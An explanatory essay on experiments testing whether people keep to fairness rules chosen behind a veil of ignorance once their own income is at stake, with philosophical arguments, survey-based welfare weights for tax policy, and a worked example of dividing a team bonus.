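Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested whether people still accept a rule chosen behind a veil of ignorance once they have to work and pay tax under it. In their earlier experiments with Eavey, most groups had agreed to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum, or floor. Suppose a group compares three societies, whose lowest and average incomes are $10,000 and $30,000 in the first, $15,000 and $27,000 in the second, and $17,000 and $21,000 in the third. Maximising the average selects the first society. Rawls's difference principle selects the third, because its lowest income is the highest of the three. With a floor of $14,000, the group picks the second, because the lowest income in the first is below the floor and the third has a lower average.

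In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer explain why such an agreement might not last. People can come to resent a rule that seemed fair before they knew their own economic position, once they feel entitled to their earnings and see how much goes in tax. They might then stop accepting the rule, or work less.

*Choosing Justice in Experimental Democracies with Production* (1990) reports an experiment in which participants did a task for pay and then gained or lost money under a redistributive rule and its tax. Overall, this did not make participants less accepting of the rule, especially if they had helped choose it. Those who had helped choose it also became more productive, while those working under a rule they had not chosen did not.

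The tax applied automatically, so these participants could not keep the money they owed. The experiment tested whether people still approved of the rule after paying the tax, which is easier than handing over money voluntarily. The productivity result is better evidence that they meant it, because work takes effort. But people may also work harder because choosing a rule makes them feel involved, regardless of whether they think it is fair.

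Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, also tested whether people keep to a choice once they know their position. Across five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who did not know their own position in the group chose a principle that favoured the worst-off more often than those who did. They were also more likely to stand by their choice later, when they knew how the assistant's help would affect them and had a selfish reason to switch. Some may have wanted to seem consistent. As with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's taxpayers, continuing to endorse a principle is also a weaker test than paying for it when one could refuse.

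### Conditions that recur

In four of these experiments, people could freely disregard what they had said or done earlier.

| Experiment | What people did first | Later decisions, compared with people who had not done so |
|---|---|---|
| Degli Antoni and colleagues | Agreed on a rule with their partner | Chose the redress rule more than twice as often |
| Marcon and colleagues | Privately stated what they should claim | No less selfish, and more selfish if they had ten minutes |
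| Kurschilgen | Privately judged which options were right, then saw their answers again | Gave up nearly twice as many tokens |
| Dengler-Roscher and colleagues | Divided money between two other people | Less selfish, but only if they were new to such experiments |

An agreement cannot be essential, although Marcon and colleagues attribute their result to the lack of one. Kurschilgen's deciders had promised nothing, and their private opinions still affected their choices. Thinking about a division before knowing one's position is not enough either, since the Granada students did this and planned to claim three-quarters of the pot. In the three experiments where behaviour became fairer, people first considered a division that took somebody else's interests into account and soon afterwards faced a closely related decision.

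The Kraków students had also made a genuine judgment about other people, but then had to translate it into a tax rate. In Granada, the students chose from the same five rules before and after learning their positions, and in Bonn the 36 choices were identical. In both experiments, it was obvious what keeping to one's judgment would mean.

The sums were also small in Granada, where students usually had a few euros at stake, and in Bonn, where deciders had a few cents. At Brown, the person in first place could lose about $80 under full equality, but nobody there had made an agreement or seen their spectator choice presented as a commitment. No experiment here shows whether either would have persuaded that person to accept the loss.

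## Using impartial judgments to decide how resources are shared

Most of the Kraków students endorsed piecework pay, but most of the low earners Czarnik could test then didn't follow that rule themselves. Whether this matters to someone who has to divide money depends on how they want to use the students' judgment.

People who use impartial judgments to decide how resources are shared may want evidence of what is just. A person with nothing to gain from a division seems better placed to judge it, which is why courts do not let people judge their own cases. If people later act selfishly when their own income is at stake, that does not contradict this premise and may support it. Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, suggest testing a veil of ignorance by comparing the judgments people make with and without it. If the two sets were the same, the veil would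 not have removed any bias. If the veil works, people's judgments should also depend less on characteristics such as their income. An effective veil should therefore produce a gap between impartial and self-interested judgments.

Others may want a fair procedure for settling a dispute. When one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice, the procedure is fair because both accept it and neither can rig it. Neither has to be right about justice. The procedure assumes, however, that they will still accept the result once they know what they got. The experiments cast doubt on that assumption wherever the result depends on people's cooperation, but not where someone else pays out the money automatically.

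A politician may instead want to forecast what people will vote for or obey. Impartial judgments can predict this only if people support a division they consider fair even when it costs them money, and the evidence from Kraków and Brown contradicts that. Czarnik called his results "rather sorry information" for anyone hoping to infer attitudes to the tax system from survey answers. That warning is too strong for attitudes, since impartial choices helped to predict Americans' and Germans' opinions on redistribution, but it is sound for votes when people know exactly how much money they will gain or lose. At Brown, assuming that everyone was selfish would have predicted the average tax almost exactly.

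### Can selfish behaviour count against a principle?

David Estlund's *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011) argues that being too selfish to do something does not remove the duty to do it. Estlund imagines a man who says he has no duty to stop dumping rubbish by the road because he is too selfish to stop. Few people would accept this excuse, and it would be no more acceptable if all of humanity offered it. Estlund agrees that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but being unwilling to do something is different from being unable to do it. A low earner in Kraków, for example, is able to enter 0% as easily as 80%.

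G. A. Cohen gave a more general argument in *Facts and Principles* (2003). Suppose someone says that colleagues should not vote on their pay after learning their shares, because people then vote selfishly. This fact supports the rule only if one also believes something like "pay should not depend on which group has more votes". If that belief rests on another fact, one can ask why that fact matters. Cohen argued that this chain of reasons must end in a principle that does not rest on any fact. In his view, facts about selfishness can help a society choose "rules of regulation", which it adopts to serve its principles and other aims, but they cannot show that a basic principle of justice is false.

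Rawls, by contrast, thought that principles of justice must be ones people can live by. Davies explains in *John Rawls and the Veil of Ignorance* that Rawls's parties must assume they will be bound by their choice after the veil lifts. Rawls argued that the strains of commitment count against maximising average utility, which might require some people to accept worse prospects for their whole lives so that others could have more.

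He also asked whether a principle would be stable, meaning that people who grew up under institutions based on it would come to want to uphold it, and for this he relied on their sense of justice. In *Liberal-egalitarianism as a fair joint commitment*, a doctoral thesis that includes the Granada experiments, Marcon points out that agreeing on principles does not logically imply that anyone will act on them. She considers it an open challenge to show that people would keep such an agreement when no authority punishes those who break it.

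In *Natural Justice* (2005), the economist Ken Binmore requires a society's rules to be self-enforcing. He treats them as an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently while everyone else keeps to it. No outside power can enforce a whole society's agreement, because the judges and police officers are members of the society too.

Suppose two people behind a veil can either toss a coin for 100 euros or take 45 each. Harsanyi's chooser prefers the toss if every euro is worth the same to them, because it gives each person 50 on average. But the loser gets nothing, would like to toss again, and has no reason to accept the first result without enforcement. If both have 45, neither would gain from going back behind the veil. Binmore concludes that bargaining behind the veil leads to something like Harsanyi's utilitarianism if an outsider enforces the agreement,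 and to something closer to Rawls's egalitarianism if nobody does.

The Kraków votes are weak evidence that piecework pay is too hard to live by. In the pairs where the tax wasted the most money, low earners would have given up almost nothing by keeping to the norm, so their refusal does not show the kind of strain Rawls had in mind. His question was about people who have grown up under a principle and must live with it, and a short experiment cannot answer it. The violation rate in Kraków also depends on the circumstances and not just on the piecework norm, since most of the Granada students kept a non-binding agreement.

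Estlund's and Cohen's arguments answer one objection to piecework pay but give no reason to favour it, and they would answer the same objection to equal pay just as well. Anyone choosing a rule must also consider what people will do under it. In the 15–60 pairs with a 10% fiscal cost, replacing the tax with a fixed transfer of 11 PLN would have left both low and high earners with more than they actually finished with on average. The transfer departs from the piecework norm, but it would have brought high earners closer to their piecework pay.

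Cohen could accept this as a good rule of regulation and still say that justice requires piecework pay or some other principle. Binmore doubts that any standard of justice exists beyond the conventions that societies have evolved. His view is awkward because which rules are stable depends on who has power. Low earners in Kraków could take money because Czarnik gave them half the voting power. If high earners had set the tax alone, they would presumably have kept it at zero. Both outcomes could last, but it is hard to believe that lasting would make each of them just. Still, who has the power to undo the result matters when the aim is to settle a dispute or predict a vote.

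### Why a veiled majority should count

Even if selfish behaviour cannot refute an impartial judgment, the most common judgment may not deserve any special weight. Paulo and Pölzler argue that it counts as evidence under two conditions. The veil of ignorance must make people more impartial, and irrelevant details such as the order of the questions must not change their answers much. If both conditions hold and most people favour a view, there is more reason to accept it. If most people don't favour it, an argument that relied on their agreement is weaker.

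In one of Paulo and Pölzler's examples, two patients need the same life-saving treatment, and there is only enough for one. In the 1990s, Peter Singer and colleagues argued that self-interested people who did not know which patient they were would save the one with the greater interest in living. They used this argument against the philosopher John Harris to defend quality-adjusted life years, which combine the length and quality of the life a treatment provides. Paulo and Pölzler point out that researchers could ask people what they would choose. This veil of ignorance would be easier to reproduce than Rawls's because it hides only which patient each person is. People might prefer to give both patients an equal chance, but the prediction about self-interested choosers could be correct even if most real people rejected the policy.

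A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows when a majority's judgment is good evidence. Suppose 101 people judge independently which of two answers is right. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if that chance falls to 40%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. A veil can remove errors due to self-interest, but if the wording misleads most respondents in the same way, a larger sample makes the wrong answer look more certain. This is a real risk, since adding one option tripled the share of Telle and Tjøtta's spectators who left incomes unchanged.

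The type of impartiality also matters. In the experiment by Aguiar and colleagues, detached observers proposed more equal divisions than veiled choosers did. Paulo and Pölzler take this to mean that the veil was less effective at making people impartial. More equal proposals alone do not show this, because an impartial person may think unequal pay is fair.

A person can also be impartial in one respect without being moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who ignores age and gender when choosing an accountant but cares only about her own interests. Similarly, a selfish person choosing behind a veil of ignorance favours no position over another only because they don't know which is theirs.

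Some philosophers would object that untrained people's intuitions are too unreliable to count. Paulo and Pölzler reply that the order and wording of questions affect philosophers' judgments too. Researchers can also exclude people who misunderstand the task, or ask philosophers the same questions.

Bruner and Lindauer (2020), in *The varieties of impartiality, or, would an egalitarian endorse the veil?*, asked people which version of the original position they found most compelling. The results suggest that no single version can play the role social contract theorists want it to. The study also found no robust relation between the principles people preferred and the versions they preferred. Reassuringly, people did not seem to pick whichever procedure would produce their favourite principle. But people who agree on how to divide money may still disagree about which procedure should decide.

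Even good evidence would not give a majority the right to bind everyone else. Rawls's parties agree unanimously because the veil of ignorance hides from them everything that could set them apart. If the Kraków majority had imposed piecework pay on the 30 students who had chosen something else, those students would not have agreed to it unless they had first agreed to accept a majority vote.

### Taxes based on impartial judgments

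Economists have begun to use impartial judgments to evaluate tax policy. Most reforms make some people richer and others poorer. To compare the gains with the losses, an economist can multiply each by a welfare weight, which is the value of an extra dollar to one person relative to an extra dollar to another. Under the UK government's Green Book and the Biden administration's version of Circular A-4, a US guide to evaluating regulations, analysts divide the people a policy affects into income groups, then weight each group's costs and benefits (Equitable Growth, 2025).

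#### Measuring the weights

Capozza and Srinivasan (2024), in *Who Should Get Money?*, derived weights from the choices of almost 4,000 Americans, most of whom acted as spectators. Participants saw pairs of recipients with different after-tax incomes, ranging from $8,000 to $500,000 a year. Each recipient started with an extra $1,500. In the main version, participants chose between moving $500 from the richer recipient to the poorer one and another reform that took *r* dollars from the richer and gave *a* dollars to the poorer. The researchers varied these amounts to find the point at which a participant would consider both reforms equally good. At that point,

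weight of the richer recipient / weight of the poorer recipient = (*a* − 500) / (*r* − 500)

Suppose a participant is indifferent between the standard reform and one that takes $1,375 from the richer recipient and gives $625 to the poorer. The second reform takes $875 more from the richer recipient and gives $125 more to the poorer. The participant therefore values $875 for the richer recipient as much as $125 for the poorer, so the ratio is 125/875, or about 0.14.

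Each participant judged six pairs. Capozza and Srinivasan then summarised the answers by assuming that a person's weight is proportional to their income raised to a power, ν. If ν is 0, everyone's dollars count equally. If it is −1, a dollar counts half as much for someone with twice the income. The average was −0.34, which makes a dollar for the person with twice the income worth 2 to the power of −0.34, or about 79 cents. (The paper gives 66 cents, apparently by subtracting 34% for the doubling.)

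For tax policy, they recommend values between −0.3 and −0.6. In their model of the US economy, these values imply average marginal tax rates (the tax on an extra dollar earned) of 41% to 53%, compared with the current average of 28%.

#### What changes when people have a stake

In one version, participants took the place of the recipient in their own income bracket, so their choices could affect their pay. The table compares this version with three in which participants were spectators. The last column follows from ν.

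| Participants' role | Recipients' incomes shown as | Money | ν | Value of a dollar to someone with twice the income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectator | Exact amounts | Real | −0.53 | 69 cents |
| Spectator | Exact amounts | Hypothetical | −0.76 | 59 cents |
| Spectator | Brackets | Real | −0.07 | 95 cents |
| Stakeholder | Brackets | Real | −0.46 | 73 cents |

A personal stake made participants favour poorer recipients much more, probably because most of them stood to gain. Anyone earning less than $53,000 could only be the poorer member of a pair, and about two-thirds of the participants in this part of the study earned less than $60,000. A government that used the spectators' weights as a forecast would have underestimated how much redistribution these people wanted for themselves. In a richer group, it could have overestimated it.

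Spectators who saw exact incomes had a ν of −0.53, compared with −0.07 for those who saw brackets. This difference of 0.46 is larger than the 0.39 that a personal stake produced. Suppose a policy gives $100 to someone who earns $35,000 and takes $120 from someone who earns $70,000. Using the weights from spectators who saw exact incomes, the loss counts as $83 and the policy is worth adopting, but using the weights from those who saw brackets, it counts as $114 and the policy fails. Both sets of weights come from impartial people deciding about real money, so excluding self-interest is not enough to settle which policy is better.

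Capozza and Srinivasan argue that taxes based on their weights would probably be socially acceptable. About 65% of participants gave more weight to poorer recipients, and 67% said in response to a survey question that they wanted more redistribution. The weights also predicted people's answers to that question about as well as their political party did. However, the correlation was only −0.37, and the question did not tell people what they would personally gain or lose, so votes on an actual tax reform could be quite different.

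The US tax system also differs from the one these weights imply. The weights that would justify current income taxes have a ν of only about −0.10. Capozza and Srinivasan calculate that politicians giving extra weight to high earners' views could account for 44% to 58% of the difference. Politicians may also be responding to voters' self-interest or to distrust of government, which the experiment deliberately left out.

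#### Whose weights, and weights of what

In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 people in the UK about life satisfaction instead of income. The median respondent considered raising someone from 9 to 10 on a ten-point scale 49% as valuable as raising someone from 2 to 3. The questions were hard, and respondents who said the questions made no sense to them gave almost equal weight to people with low and high satisfaction, while those who understood gave much more weight to the least satisfied. Layard and Oparina regard the right weights as an ethical question with no scientific answer, but think that political decisions should take account of what the public believes.

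*Distributional weighting and welfare-equity tradeoffs* distinguishes two reasons for giving poor people more weight. The first is that an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person's well-being, and the second is a special concern for the poor as a matter of fairness. The paper supports weights based on the first reason but argues that the second involves moral judgments that democratically accountable decision-makers should make.

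The spectators' choices combine both reasons. If an analyst has already adjusted a policy's benefits because money matters more to the poor, applying the spectators' weights as well would count that reason twice. A single set of weights also hides disagreement, since about a third of the participants gave richer recipients more weight. In *What is the General Welfare?*, Manski (2025) argues that economists should represent the variety of people's actual preferences, including their ideas of equity. An analyst could do this by reporting whether a policy passes under each of several sets of weights.

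In a plan for a new study, also called *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2025) proposed a simpler choice between a reform and no change. They planned to ask 2,000 people the same questions twice, four weeks apart, and to make some of them check the consequences of their choices. This should show whether the weights are stable and how many reflect mistakes. Participants would have no personal stake, so the study will not show whether people would accept taxes based on their own weights.

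### Dividing a team bonus

Suppose a team of five has to share a bonus of 2,400 euros. Before the month begins, everyone except Leo says the bonus should follow the piecework norm, while Leo thinks a team should share equally. The team completes 120 orders that month, so piecework pays 20 euros an order.

| Member | Orders | Piecework pay | Equal pay | Change if the team switches to equal pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
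| Karin | 10 | €200 | €480 | +€280 |
| Leo | 15 | €300 | €480 | +€180 |
| Mara | 20 | €400 | €480 | +€80 |
| Nils | 25 | €500 | €480 | −€20 |
| Olga | 50 | €1,000 | €480 | −€520 |

If the team votes at the end of the month and everyone votes for the scheme that pays them more, equal pay wins by three votes to two, even though four of the five had endorsed piecework. The result depends on Mara. If she keeps to her earlier view, piecework wins and it costs her only 80 euros. Predicting the vote therefore requires knowing how tempted she is to switch, and the average member's loyalty to the norm is much less informative.

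A late vote has advantages. The people who did the work decide, and they can consider facts nobody foresaw, such as Olga having received all the easy orders. But nothing stops a majority from changing their minds because they would gain money, and taking more than half of Olga's bonus.

If the team decides before the month begins, nobody can choose a rule to suit a result they already know. This works only if they cannot guess the result. At Brown, participants who chose a tax before knowing where they would rank, but expected to finish near the top, chose almost no tax. If Olga is always the fastest, she and Karin already know which rule will pay each of them more.

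The team also has to make sure the decision takes effect. Having the payroll office apply the rule automatically would be safer than relying on an agreement that members could break, as many of the Granada students did. An early decision can still miss something important. For example, if Nils spends two days training Karin, he completes fewer orders and loses money for helping the team.

The team could instead ask colleagues from another department to divide the bonus. These outsiders would gain nothing from any division, and they could take Nils's training into account. But they may know less about the work, and they have their own views of fairness, so whoever selects them may in effect choose the rule for dividing the bonus. Leo might benefit from asking for outsiders, since the detached observers in the German experiment leaned towards equality, although nobody there had earned the money.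 An outsider who is the top performer in their own department might sympathise with Olga. The outsiders' answer may also depend on whether the team asks them what each person should receive or whether to change the piecework payments.

None of these methods can show whether Leo or the other four are right about fairness. A compromise that respects both views could pay half the bonus by orders and half equally, giving the five members 340, 390, 440, 490 and 740 euros. Karin, Leo and Mara would still gain by switching to equal pay at the end of the month, so the compromise needs as much protection from a late vote as piecework does.

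The team could combine the methods by agreeing on a rule in advance, asking an outsider to settle cases the rule doesn't cover, and letting members change the rule only for future bonuses. Karin could still argue that piecework is unfair, but winning the argument would not raise her payment for the month that just ended.
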